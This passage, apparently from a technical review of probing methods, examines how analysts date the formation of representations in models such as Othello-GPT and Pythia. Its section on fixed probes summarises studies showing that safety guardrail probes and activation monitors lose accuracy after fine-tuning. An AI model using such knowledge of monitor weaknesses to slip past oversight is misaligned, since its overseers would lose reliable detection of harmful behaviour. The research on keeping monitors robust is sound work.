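Jin and Rinard measured the robot's position relative to its starting point, but its direction in absolute terms. Like colour in Othello, absolute direction combines two variables, here $d_0$ and $k$, in a way that a linear probe can't reproduce. The network writes one program for five starting grids, so $k$ is the same for all five while $d_0$ can differ, and storing them separately could therefore be useful.

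Fitting a linear probe for $k$ at each checkpoint would test this conjecture. That probe would need its own untrained baseline, since $k$ is only a difference between two token counts and the probe might recover it at step 0. A second hidden layer adds another 10 points, which is some evidence against the conjecture, because one hidden layer should be enough to combine $d_0$ and $k$ if the network stored them cleanly.

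The probe with two hidden layers scored highest on the true meanings of the instructions, but it was also the hardest to check against altered meanings. Over the second half of training, Jin and Rinard compared the share of correct programs with the gap between each probe's scores on the true and altered (adversarial) meanings. A linear fit had an $R^2$ of 0.72 for the linear probe and 0.77 for the probe with one hidden layer. For the probe with two hidden layers, the $R^2$ was 0.25 and the fit was not statistically significant. That probe's higher score is therefore a poor guide to when the network learned the true meanings.

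Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, made a similar comparison with edits instead of probes. Their task uses sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". They assumed that the model keeps track of whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA, and tested this in four steps:

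1. Apply a reversible map to the activations for two sentences.
2. Replace the part of the first result that is supposed to hold the name order with the same part of the second.
3. Reverse the map and let the model finish its computation.
4. Check whether it now predicts the name that the swapped order implies.

They trained the map to make this succeed and compared linear maps with nonlinear ones of one to eight layers. The model, Pythia-410M, begins to solve the task around step 3,000. The eight-layer map was nearly perfect at every checkpoint, including the untrained one. The four-layer map was similar except for a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced, and the linear map came close only in the fully trained model. Simpler maps therefore gave later onsets, and the linear map's onset roughly followed the model's ability to do the task.

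The early success of the deep maps doesn't show that the model represented the name order from the start. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, some map can make any network appear to implement any algorithm for a task the network solves. Their maps failed when trained and tested on different names, so the maps had evidently learned rules for particular names. This favours the explanation that the map itself computed the name order at the early checkpoints.

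### Should linear form count as formation?

The best argument for requiring linear form is that the rest of the network can easily use information stored that way. Each neuron and attention head begins by taking weighted sums of the activations, so a fact stored along a direction is available to all of them in one step. Nanda and colleagues suggest that this may be why networks develop linear representations.

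Linear form also makes it possible to find out where a fact comes from. In a transformer, each component adds its output to a running total. If $o_k$ is the output of component $k$, including the initial token vectors, then a linear probe's score splits exactly into contributions,

$$w\cdot h=\sum_k w\cdot o_k$$

Nanda and colleagues used the exact breakdown of a linear probe's score to trace how Othello-GPT works out which squares are empty. The probe's accuracy at telling empty squares from occupied ones was 76.8% before the first layer's attention and 98.9% just after it. Repeating the calculation at each checkpoint could show which component produced a rise in the curve. A nonlinear probe's score can't be broken down exactly in this way.

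But a network can use a fact without storing it in linear form. Every transformer layer has a nonlinear block, which can multiply $m$ and $p$ just as a nonlinear probe can. Othello-GPT could therefore act on a disc's absolute colour without storing it along a direction. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) makes the related point that a network can reach high training accuracy even though its activations have poor linear structure. This argument is strongest for intermediate layers, because a language model's final readout is a single matrix, and whatever it uses to score the next token must be available there as a weighted sum of the activations.

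A network can also keep encoding a state after linear probes can no longer read it. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed DIAMOND, a network that simulates Atari games by compressing each picture and then expanding it. In Breakout, linear probes for the ball's horizontal position had an $R^2$ of 0.81 at the most compressed layer and $-0.27$ at a later one, where a nonlinear probe reached 0.91. If something similar happened during training, the linear probes' $R^2$ would fall even though the network still encoded the ball's position.

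The size of that gap may be misleading, however. A negative $R^2$ on held-out pictures means the linear probe did worse than if its weights had been zero and it had always predicted the average. It must have fitted patterns in its training pictures that didn't hold in the held-out ones, and with a stronger penalty on its weights it might have recovered some of the ball's position. The same kind of overfitting could also make a linear probe's onset late.

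Whether a representation is linear also depends on the label the probe predicts. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron equal to the square of the distance between two objects. The neuron represents squared distance linearly and distance nonlinearly, and nothing about it determines which description is right. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear form because their linear map followed the model's performance, but they say they can't justify this intuition formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so it too may have learned part of the task.

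*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates whether information is present, whether a linear probe can decode it, and how complex a decoder needs to be. A study of checkpoints can show when the last two change during training. For Othello, linear decodability is a sensible criterion for when the board becomes easy for later layers to read. A nonlinear probe can show that the network computed some of the board earlier, if the probe is clearly more accurate for boards that follow the real rules than for boards that follow altered ones.

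Probe labels should not be chosen only because they fit the finished network. The labels "mine" and "theirs" fit Othello-GPT at the end of training, but an early checkpoint might represent squares as black or white and switch later. A linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" would then put the onset at the switch and miss the earlier board representation, which a linear probe for black and white would have found.

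## How much of an onset date comes from the analyst's choices?

Once a researcher has settled on a probe and labels, the result is still a curve, and it takes several more decisions to turn that curve into a date. The most obvious is the threshold. Suppose that a probe's accuracy climbs smoothly from 0.74, roughly where a probe on untrained Othello-GPT starts, to 0.98. With $x=\log_{10}(\text{step})$, let the climb follow a logistic curve with its midpoint at 3.5 and a width of 0.25:

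$$A(x)=0.74+\frac{0.24}{1+e^{-(x-3.5)/0.25}}$$

Setting $A(x)=\tau$ and solving for $x$ gives

$$x_{\text{onset}}=3.5+0.25\,\ln\frac{\tau-0.74}{0.98-\tau}$$

| Threshold | Onset (step) | Onset if every score is off by one point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1,700 | 1,500 to 1,900 |
| 0.90 | 4,700 | 4,200 to 5,300 |
| 0.95 | 9,700 | 8,000 to 12,600 |

Any of these thresholds would look reasonable in a paper, yet the latest onset comes after nearly six times as many training steps as the earliest. The highest threshold also gives the least stable onset date, because the curve is almost flat there and a small error in measured accuracy can shift the date by many steps.

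A shared threshold can also give different onset dates to two labels that the network learns together. Suppose a second label's curve has the same start and width as the first label's and is also halfway up at step 3,200, but levels off at 0.92. At a threshold of 0.90, its onset is step 10,500, compared with 4,700 for the first label. Defining onset as the halfway point would remove this difference, but the date would then depend on where each curve starts and ends.

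The choice of score can also make a gradual change look sudden. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many abilities seem to appear abruptly in larger language models because researchers score them all-or-nothing, and that the same abilities improve smoothly under scores that give partial credit. Checkpoint curves have the same problem. If a probe has accuracy $A$ on each of a board's 64 squares and its errors are independent, it gets the whole board right with probability $A^{64}$. On the example curve, this probability stays below 4% until step 9,700 and then climbs to 27%. A linear horizontal axis can also make the rise look sudden. The middle 80% of the example's rise runs from about step 900 to step 11,200, a more than tenfold increase in training, but it fills only 7% of the plot if the axis ends at step 143,000,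 as Pythia's training does.

### Four onsets in one language model

In a study of OLMo-2 1B, Reblitz-Richardson applied one threshold to four accuracy curves with different ceilings. The study used 37 checkpoints from step 0 to step 36,000, or about 76 billion tokens. At each checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson averaged the activations over each sentence's tokens, fitted a linear probe at each of the 16 layers, and averaged the 16 test accuracies. Onset was the first checkpoint where this average accuracy reached 0.70.

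The four datasets each contain 200 to 240 pairs of nearly identical sentences. In the first dataset, one sentence has a morally loaded word and the other a neutral one ("betrayed" or "greeted"). The second swaps a positive adjective for a negative one. In the third, both sentences have the same verb, and a milder word changes the moral meaning, as when someone gives a last loaf of bread to a "hungry" or a "wealthy" stranger. The fourth pairs grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones.

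| Dataset | Onset (step) | Accuracy at onset | Accuracy at step 36,000 | Word-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | 1,000 | 0.760 | 0.960 | 0.86 |
| Sentiment | 2,000 | 0.790 | 0.976 | 0.80 |
| Moral meaning in context | 5,000 | 0.709 | 0.769 | 0.63 |
| Grammar | 6,000 | 0.717 | 0.774 | 0.59 |

The word-only baseline is the accuracy of a classifier that sees which words a sentence contains, but not their order, and doesn't use the network. Across all four datasets, the higher the baseline, the earlier the onset. This ordering would occur by chance only once in 24 times. Reblitz-Richardson accepts that the onsets therefore can't separate learning to combine words from the ease of telling the sentences apart by their words.

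At the reported onset on the first two datasets, the probe's average score across layers was still below that of the word-only baseline, a simple word count. If onset were defined as beating that baseline, both dates would be later.

The threshold also falls at different points on the curves. The probe for morally loaded words started at 0.586, so 0.70 is 30% of the way to its final score. The probe for moral meaning in context started below 0.60 and finished at 0.769, so 0.70 is at least about 60% of the way. With a threshold of 0.80, the last two datasets would have no onset.

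Reblitz-Richardson also describes the first two curves as steps that rise from chance to their plateau within a single 1,000-step interval, and the other two as gradual. But accuracy on morally loaded words was at most 0.76 at step 1,000 and had reached 0.94 by step 4,000, so a good part of that rise came after the first interval.

### Transfer between sentence constructions

To test whether the network represents moral meaning beyond particular words, Reblitz-Richardson divided the 200 pairs from the third dataset into four constructions. The constructions differ in where the moral difference lies, which can be the motive (lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" someone), the person affected, the consequence, or someone's role (freeing an "innocent" or a "guilty" prisoner). A probe learns from three constructions and then classifies the fourth, which shares almost no distinguishing words with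 the other three.

On the fully trained network, the probe averaged 0.848 on constructions it had not seen, close to the 0.858 it reached when trained on all four. The word-only classifier scored 0.598. Early in the network's training, the probe's transfer accuracy rose from 0.55 at step 0 to 0.667 at step 2,000, passed 0.70 by step 3,000, and levelled off near 0.82 by about step 9,000.

This transfer is better evidence than the order of the onsets, but it doesn't establish that the network combines words. "Protect", "safe" and "innocent" are all pleasant words, while "humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" are unpleasant. A word-only classifier treats these words as unrelated, but a trained network may place pleasant and unpleasant words at opposite ends of one direction. A probe could then transfer between constructions without using the rest of the sentence. Some pairs don't fit this explanation.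 For example, the unpleasant word "hungry" belongs to the moral sentence and the pleasant word "wealthy" to the immoral one. Repeating the test on the network's initial token vectors, before any layer mixes them, would show how much of the transfer needs only single words.

The transfer curve passed 0.70 two thousand steps before the ordinary curve for the same sentences, even though transfer is the harder test. A likely reason is the choice of layers, since the ordinary curve averages all 16, whereas the paper gives the comparable score of 0.858 for layer 7 alone.

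### Noise tolerance and activation size

To see past the accuracy plateau, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the activations. How much damage the noise does depends on how far each example lies from the probe's boundary. With $y$ equal to $+1$ or $-1$ for the two classes, that distance is

$$d=\frac{y\,(w\cdot h+b)}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

which is negative if the probe gets the example wrong. Adding normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate shifts the example towards or away from the boundary by a random amount, also with standard deviation $\sigma$. The probe is then right with probability $\Phi(d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every example were at the same distance, accuracy would fall to 0.6 when $\sigma$ is about four times that distance.

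Reblitz-Richardson tried noise levels from 0.1 to 100, each about three times the one before, and recorded the lowest level that brought accuracy below 0.6. Averaged over layers, this critical noise rose from 0.5 at step 0 to 18.3 at step 4,000, then fell to 4.7 by step 36,000. The network seemed to keep changing and become more fragile after accuracy had levelled off.

The later decline could also have come from shrinking activations. By the formula, if all activations shrink by some factor, so do the distances, and the same noise does more damage. Reblitz-Richardson checked this by rescaling each layer's activations to the same average size at every checkpoint and refitting the probes. The critical noise was then 13.8 at step 4,000 and 15.0 at step 36,000, so most of the decline had come from activation size. Rescaling also removed most of the difference between layers. At step 36,000,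 it reduced the ratio of late-layer to early-layer critical noise from 7.1 to about two.

The flattened curve suggests that activations change size between checkpoints, so studies that compare checkpoints need rescaled noise. Reblitz-Richardson still recommends unscaled noise for comparisons within a layer, including those between checkpoints, on the grounds that a layer's scale is fixed. That reasoning holds for two labels compared at the same checkpoint.

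Noise tolerance also depends on an accuracy threshold. If a probe scores below 0.6 without any noise, its critical noise is automatically 0.1, the lowest level tried. Probes for moral meaning in context scored below 0.6 for roughly the first 2,000 steps, so some of the early rise in their noise tolerance only reflects accuracy passing 0.6.

The measure may still detect differences that accuracy misses. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned separate copies of the step-1,000 checkpoint on fables and fairy tales, on repeated moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and on texts by Darwin. Probe accuracy at each copy's best layer was 0.74 or 0.75, but the copy trained on moral statements tolerated the least noise. Rescaling removed about two-thirds of the difference. The remaining difference between that copy and the one trained on fables and fairy tales was barely distinguishable from zero (95%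 interval 0.01 to 0.91).

### Choosing a layer

Averaging probe scores over layers delays the measured onset of structure that only a few layers hold. If probes recovered the board perfectly in three of 16 layers and scored 0.60 in the other 13, the average would be 0.675, still below a threshold of 0.70. The average passes the threshold only when the information is readable across much of the network.

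Taking the best layer at each checkpoint avoids this, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Reblitz-Richardson also fitted separate probes for six moral themes, such as fairness and loyalty, with 16 test examples per theme, and reported the best layer's score. On the untrained network these scores were between 62.5% and 75%. If each of 16 layers guessed independently on 16 examples, the best layer would average 72%. Real layers make similar errors, so the inflation should be smaller, but the untrained scores are still weak evidence that the probes had found anything. By step 3,000 every theme had reached 100% at least once, far higher than guessing could produce.

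A researcher can avoid this inflation by choosing the layer on validation examples and scoring it on separate test examples. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* leaves out an older set of results because the best layer was chosen by test accuracy. In the same study, the gap in probe accuracy between the best layer and the last layer of a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model grew to 0.317 over training, so the choice between those layers also mattered.

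The analyst has to decide whether to probe one layer throughout training or choose a layer again at each checkpoint, and validation data don't settle the question. Keeping one layer makes the points easier to compare, but the curve misses structure that appears first in another layer. Choosing again each time lets the curve track structure that moves between layers, but the choice becomes arbitrary once several layers are near 100% accuracy. In a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model, the best layer for morally loaded words was layer 19 about halfway through training and layer 10 at the end, and Reblitz-Richardson describes both simply as "mid-network". Plotting every layer at every checkpoint, as the AlphaZero study did, avoids the choice.

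### Noise from fitting the probe

Refitting a probe with a different random seed can move an onset by thousands of steps. For moral meaning in context, Reblitz-Richardson repeated the analysis with four random splits into training and test sentences. The onsets were 4,000, 4,000, 7,000 and 7,000 steps. The table's figure of 5,000 is the onset of the average curve, while the four onsets average 5,500.

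The shift in the date is roughly the error in accuracy divided by the slope of the curve:

$$\delta t\approx\frac{\delta A}{A'(t)}$$

At step 5,000, the standard deviation across the four splits was 2.5 percentage points. The average curve gained only six more points over the next 31,000 steps, so an error of that size could easily shift the estimated onset by a few thousand steps.

The order of the grammar and moral meaning onsets is unresolved. Grammar had an onset at step 6,000 in its only run, and two of the four runs for moral meaning had later onsets. Reblitz-Richardson nonetheless describes the moral curve as always falling between sentiment and grammar.

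The probe for morally loaded words has a smaller inconsistency. Its accuracy at step 1,000 is 0.760 in one of the paper's tables and 0.731 in another. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it mentions that the probe's starting weights were random and not reproducible in the main runs. Both figures pass a threshold of 0.70, but a threshold of 0.75 would put the onset at step 1,000 using the first figure and at step 2,000 or later using the second.

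### Requiring a sustained gain

Random error also biases a plain threshold towards early dates, because a single score pushed above the threshold by chance is enough to set the date. If true accuracy stays at 0.67 for ten checkpoints and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.025, each checkpoint has an 11.5% chance of scoring above 0.70. The chance that at least one of the ten does is 71%. The chance that three consecutive checkpoints do is about 1%.

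He and colleagues used a stricter rule of this kind. They fitted probes to the rows of Pythia's readout, where each row belongs to one token, to find out when the rows came to reflect categories of meaning such as nouns for animals. If $A(t_k)$ is the accuracy at the $k$-th checkpoint, their onset is the first $t_k$ for which

$$A(t_j)\ge\max\bigl(0.55,\;A(0)+0.05\bigr)\quad\text{for } j=k,\,k+1,\,k+2$$

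In the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, all 35 categories met this condition by step 1,000, and 19 had their onset at step 256. An analyst can apply the same rule to probes on activations. For the example curve at the start of this section, the rule requires an accuracy of 0.79, which gives an onset near step 1,500.

The two rules differ most when the untrained baseline is high. He and colleagues also probed the activations of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia for whether the first or second of two people named in a short story receives an object. The probe's accuracy was 0.928 before Pythia had any training. A plain threshold of 0.90 would put the onset at step 0, while a required gain of 0.05 would put it where accuracy reaches 0.978. A probe that starts above 0.95 can never meet the gain rule, the same problem as with empty squares in chess.

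Requiring three checkpoints helps less when the errors are not independent. A probing study usually uses the same test sentences at every checkpoint, so an unusually easy test set can raise three scores in a row as easily as one. This may be why the four splits of the moral dataset gave such different onsets. The number of training steps that three checkpoints span also varies. Among the 32 checkpoints that He and colleagues selected, three neighbouring ones can span 384 steps early in training and 28,000 near the end. The rule will also miss a structure that forms and disappears within that span.

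### Gaps between checkpoints and onsets before the first one

If there is no measurement error and no earlier crossing that reversed, the true onset lies somewhere between the previous checkpoint and the measured onset. This applies to every measured onset, including step 1,000 for morally loaded words. The width of that interval depends on which checkpoints the developers released. Pythia has 154 per model, at step 0, at powers of two from 1 to 512, and at every thousandth step after that. TinyLlama's first intermediate checkpoint is at step 5,000, and SmolLM3 has one every 40,000 steps. With SmolLM3's spacing, all three thresholds in the opening example would give an onset of 40,000.

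The uncertainty is larger when comparing two onsets. If one measure first passes its threshold at $t_i$ and another at a later checkpoint $t_j$, the true lead $\Delta$ satisfies

$$t_{j-1}-t_i<\Delta<t_j-t_{i-1}$$

When two onsets are dated to neighbouring checkpoints, the true gap between them could be as small as zero. On two grammar tasks, He and colleagues found that a probe on the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model could detect whether the subject was singular or plural at step 512, while the model was still choosing verb forms at chance. By step 1,000, the next checkpoint compared, the model's choices had improved too. The researchers note that the checkpoints are too far apart to resolve the probe's lead.

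When accuracy is already above the threshold at the first sampled checkpoint, the study gives only an upper limit on the onset date. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) found nearly perfect probe scores in six sizes of Pythia at step 1,000, the earliest checkpoint in the study. Without the same probe's score at step 0, it is unclear how much of that performance came from training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* had a similar problem in one of its analyses, and based its claims there on how steeply the curves rose and where they ended instead of on onsets.

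Leaving out early checkpoints can also change the description of later training. He et al. decomposed the readout of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model into directions that many tokens share, and sorted these by when each was strongest. With checkpoints from step 0 onward, 24% of the directions were strong early and then decayed, but the share fell to 0.02% when they repeated the decomposition from step 256 onward.

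### Duplicated checkpoints

A date can also be wrong because a checkpoint file doesn't contain the weights from the step on its label. Xun describes two such faults in the public files of Pythia-2.8B, both of which became known in 2026. In one, the standard model's files were copies of the same steps' files from a sister model trained on text with duplicate passages removed. In the other, the files for steps 0 to 6,300 were identical. Xun takes the second fault from a March 2026 report on the GitHub page of EleutherAI, Pythia's developer.

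The second fault would invalidate an onset date. If the repeated files held untrained weights, the probe curve would stay flat and then jump at the first correct checkpoint, even if the network had learned the label thousands of steps earlier. If they held trained weights, the structure would seem present at step 0, and the researcher would have no untrained baseline. The first fault leaves the steps in the right order, but a researcher comparing the two models would be comparing one model with itself.

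Xun detected the problem by hashing the weights. A hash is a short string computed from data, and two checkpoints with the same hash almost certainly have the same weights. Xun required every checkpoint of a model to have a different hash, and replaced the faulty files before running the experiments. Comparing hashes within one model is enough to find repeated steps, but finding copies from the sister model requires comparing them across models too. Hashing the weights is safer than hashing the whole file, because the same weights saved in two formats would produce different file hashes. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* excluded Pythia-2.8B because of its duplicate weights.

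Hashes can't reveal a checkpoint that is unique but faulty. He and colleagues found one at step 116,000 of the one-billion-parameter Pythia model. They took activations from step 47,000 and decoded them with readouts from three later checkpoints. The average next-token loss was 2.50 with the readout from step 102,000, 5.55 with step 116,000, and 2.95 with step 130,000. Since the activations were the same, the spike must come from the step 116,000 readout. A probe on the activations could miss this fault, but measuring the model's own loss on a fixed text at every checkpoint would probably expose it.

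## What does a fixed probe show that a fresh probe does not?

A fixed probe keeps the same weights at every checkpoint, so its accuracy depends on where the network stores the board as well as on whether the board is readable. A probe fitted at the end of training and applied to earlier checkpoints shows when the network first stored the board in its final form. A probe fitted early and applied to later checkpoints shows how long the early form lasted.

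The most complete design is to fit a probe at every checkpoint and score each probe at every checkpoint. Let $P(s,t)$ be the accuracy at checkpoint $t$ of the probe fitted at checkpoint $s$. The fresh-probe curve is the diagonal of this table, $P(t,t)$, and the backward curve is $P(T,t)$, where $T$ is the last checkpoint. The full table takes little more compute than the fresh-probe curve, because the probes are already fitted and scoring them is fast.

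A fixed probe, fitted at the end of training, can't learn anything from the earlier checkpoints it is tested on. A fresh probe on untrained Othello-GPT scores well above chance because it learns which random vector belongs to which move. The fixed probe's weights are suited to the trained vectors, so it should score little better than chance on the untrained network. If it succeeds at step 2,000, the network at that step already stores something related to the board along the directions it uses at the end of training.

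With ample data, no fixed probe can beat the best probe of the same family at a given checkpoint, so $P(s,t)\le P(t,t)$. The backward curve therefore never reaches a given threshold before the fresh curve does. If a fixed probe beats the fresh one by more than noise, the fresh probe probably has too few examples or too strong a regularization penalty.

### A direction that turns

A simple model shows how the two kinds of probe come apart. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, equally often, and let the activations at checkpoint $t$ be

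$$h=\mu\,y\,u_t+\varepsilon$$

where $u_t$ is a direction of length 1 and $\varepsilon$ is normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. The best linear probe points along $u_t$. It is right with probability $\Phi(\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With $\mu/\sigma=2$, this is 97.7%.

Now suppose that the direction turns by an angle $\theta$ during training. A fresh probe turns with it and still scores 97.7%. A probe fitted along the old direction $u_s$ computes

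$$u_s\cdot h=\mu\,y\cos\theta+u_s\cdot\varepsilon$$

The signal has shrunk by a factor of $\cos\theta$ and the noise is as large as before, so the accuracy is $\Phi(2\cos\theta)$.

| Angle | Fresh probe | Fixed probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 30° | 97.7% | 95.8% |
| 45° | 97.7% | 92.1% |
| 60° | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 90° | 97.7% | 50.0% |
| 180° | 97.7% | 2.3% |

A turn of 30° lowers the fixed probe's accuracy by less than two points, so the probe can easily miss a modest change. Larger turns reduce accuracy much more. In 512 dimensions, two random directions are nearly always within a few degrees of a right angle, so if the network moved the label to an unrelated direction, the fixed probe's accuracy would fall close to 50%.

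A fixed probe's score alone doesn't show whether the direction turned or the separation $\mu/\sigma$ shrank. The score falls to 84.1% if the direction turns by 60°, but also if the direction stays the same and the separation falls from 2 to 1. A fresh probe distinguishes these cases, because its score stays at 97.7% when the direction turns but falls to 84.1% when the separation shrinks.

### Every probe on every checkpoint

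The full table can show when the form changed. In the following invented example, the separation is always 2, and the direction is 0°, 70°, 80° and 90° at four successive checkpoints. Each row is one probe, and the entries are percentages.

| Probe fitted at step | Scored at 1,000 | Scored at 4,000 | Scored at 16,000 | Scored at 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 75.3 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
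| 4,000 | 75.3 | 97.7 | 97.6 | 97.0 |
| 16,000 | 63.6 | 97.6 | 97.7 | 97.6 |
| 64,000 | 50.0 | 97.0 | 97.6 | 97.7 |

The diagonal is flat, so fresh probes would show no change after step 1,000. The bottom row jumps between steps 1,000 and 4,000, and a researcher with only the final probe might conclude that the network learned the label then. The table as a whole shows that the label was readable throughout and that its direction changed sharply once. A probe trained at any of the last three checkpoints also works on the other two.

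*Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) includes a table showing how well probes trained at one checkpoint work at later ones. The probes predict how well a language model will do on benchmark tasks. The study trained them at seven checkpoints of the eight-billion-parameter model Apertus, from step 400,000 to step 2,627,000. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. Probes from early checkpoints kept AUCs between 0.716 and 0.768, and the earliest still reached about 0.74 at the last checkpoint. Another kind of probe in the same study transferred worse, and in one case its AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.56.

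This suggests that some directions stay usable through most of a long training run. But the first of these checkpoints comes 15% of the way through, well after the onsets reported in most checkpoint studies. Also, the label is the model's own performance, which can change during training, whereas the correct board for a list of moves stays the same.

### When both probes lose accuracy

In practice, the scores of fixed and fresh probes often both fall, but by different amounts. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* compared the two kinds of probe on a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model during reinforcement learning that rewarded correct code. The prompts were unrelated to code. Each listed pairs of an entity and a task, followed by distracting text and a question about one entity's task. The probe had to predict that task from the model's activations. A probe fitted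 before this training fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while probes refitted at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792.

The fixed probe lost 0.150 and the fresh probe lost 0.072. The paper concludes only that the fixed probe became less compatible with later checkpoints. It rejects attributing 0.072 of the fixed probe's loss to information the network lost and the remaining 0.078 to rotation.

Dividing the accuracy drop into loss and rotation can fail even in simple cases. Suppose a network stores a label along two perpendicular directions, with a separation of 2 along the first and 1.5 along the second. A probe that combines them has a total separation of $\sqrt{2^2+1.5^2}=2.5$ and scores 99.4%. Training then erases the label from the first direction and leaves the second unchanged. A fresh probe scores $\Phi(1.5)=93.3\%$. The fixed probe still puts most of its weight on the first direction,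 which now contains only noise, and scores $\Phi(0.9)=81.6\%$. Subtracting the scores would attribute 6.1 points to loss and 11.7 to rotation, although nothing rotated.

Interference can also lower a fixed probe's score without lowering a fresh probe's, just as rotation does. Suppose the label stays along its old direction with a separation of 2, but the network starts to write an unrelated quantity along the same direction, such as how far the game has gone. If this quantity has three times the variance of the existing noise, the total noise doubles in standard deviation and the fixed probe falls to 84.1%. If the network also stores the quantity somewhere else, a fresh probe can subtract it and return to 97.7%. A 60° turn gives the same two scores, even though the label hasn't moved in this case.

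A fall in the fresh curve doesn't prove that information was lost, either. The network may have put it in a form that a linear probe can't read, or the probe's penalty may have become stronger relative to the size of the activations. The fall may not even be robust in this case, because elsewhere the paper reports no detected trend in refitted probes during code-reward training. (It also steered the model with probe directions, which bears on use instead of readability.)

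### Shifts and stale probes

A fixed probe can lose accuracy because its cutoff is wrong, even when its direction is still good. If every activation moves by the same vector $c$, every example's score changes by $w\cdot c$. The examples keep their order, so the AUC is unchanged, but some now fall on the wrong side of the cutoff. In the model with separation 2, a shift of $2\sigma$ along the probe's direction would make the probe right almost always on one class and half the time on the other, for an accuracy of 75%.

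*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studied safety probes, which flag unwanted inputs or outputs. When these probes were refitted after a model update, the median change in AUC was within 0.01 of zero, even though the old probe's false-alarm rate had moved away from its target. The paper also cites concurrent work on compressed models, in which subtracting the new model's average activation removed most of the damage at a fixed cutoff. A checkpoint study can also subtract each checkpoint's average activation, since this needs no labels. Reporting AUC beside accuracy would also show whether only the cutoff has failed.

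*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports the largest test of fixed probes so far. Duan fitted linear probes to two finished language models, with about two and seven billion parameters. The probes detected harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Duan then updated the models in twelve ways and scored the old probes again, at six layers and with five training samples for each probe, making 2,520 comparisons.

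Quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits, hardly affected the probes. The median AUC fell by at most 0.006, and no more than 3.3% of the probes in any group lost 0.05 or more. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small matrices added to the existing weights, caused losses of at least 0.05 in 43% of cases, and LoRA on top of a quantized model did so in 54%. Probes for personal information were the most fragile, with losses this large in 57% of comparisons, compared with 8% for refusal probes. Some of the fine-tuning targeted refusals directly, so training a behaviour doesn't necessarily spoil the probe for it.

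In 42 cases that Duan checked, refitting recovered a median of 98.1% of what the fixed probes had lost. Duan concludes that the information usually survived but the old direction no longer matched it. Near-complete recovery can't establish a rotation, as the examples of the erased copy and the added interference show, but it does make a large loss of linearly readable information unlikely.

These updates are also much smaller than the changes in early pretraining. If adding a set of small matrices can make a probe fail in nearly half the cases, a fixed probe's failure across thousands of pretraining steps is weak evidence that the earlier checkpoint did not encode the label.

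### Changing the reader and keeping the activations

A language model contains a reader that nobody has to fit with labels, namely its readout. He and colleagues used the readouts from different checkpoints as a set of fixed readers. If $h$ is the final activation and $w_v$ is the readout row for token $v$, the token's score is $h\cdot w_v$. If the activation and the row become $h'$ and $w'_v$ at a later checkpoint, the score changes by

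$$h'\cdot w'_v-h\cdot w_v=(h'-h)\cdot w_v+h'\cdot(w'_v-w_v)$$

An improvement in the model's answers can therefore come from the activations, from the readout, or from both. To isolate the readout's part, He and colleagues kept the activations of checkpoint $t$ and applied the readout of checkpoint $s$. On a task with one correct and one wrong answer, the reader succeeds when

$$h^{(t)}\cdot\bigl(w^{(s)}_{\text{correct}}-w^{(s)}_{\text{wrong}}\bigr)>0$$

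The difference between the two rows serves as a probe's weights. Using the last checkpoint's readout gives the backward design, except that the weights come from the model's own training.

The simplest grammar task has 320 prompts, such as "The keys to the cabinet", each combining one of 20 nouns, singular or plural, with one of eight phrases. The noun nearest the verb is always singular, so it gives no clue to the right form. The other tasks in the table use longer constructions or test the choice between "herself" and "himself". All scores are from step 512, less than 0.4% of the way through training, except those for the probe at step 0 and the readout at the end of training.

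| Model and task | Probe at step 0 | Probe | Own readout | Best other readout | Own readout at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.9B, simple agreement | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 6.9B, agreement across a phrase | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 6.9B, "herself" or "himself" | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| 1B, simple agreement | 0.45 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 1B, agreement across a clause | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.79 |

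The "best other readout" comes from a search over the intermediate checkpoints, excluding the model's own and the final one. He and colleagues chose it on half of the prompts and scored it on the other half. (Choosing and scoring on the same prompts would have favoured it.)

On simple agreement in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, the gap between the probe and the model's own answers remains under every intermediate readout. The probe scored 0.60 at step 0, so training accounts for most of its accuracy but perhaps not all. Probes trained on the words of the prompt, or on random numbers in place of the activations, stayed near chance. There was no such gap for "herself" and "himself", where the probe was barely above its step-0 score at step 512 and later improved together with the model's answers.

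If the only problem were that the model's readout hadn't yet learned to use the activations, a later readout should have done better. None of the intermediate readouts did, which suggests that the activations still had to change before a readout could express the subject's number. A fresh probe can't show that this change was still needed, because it finds the number wherever it is in the activations.

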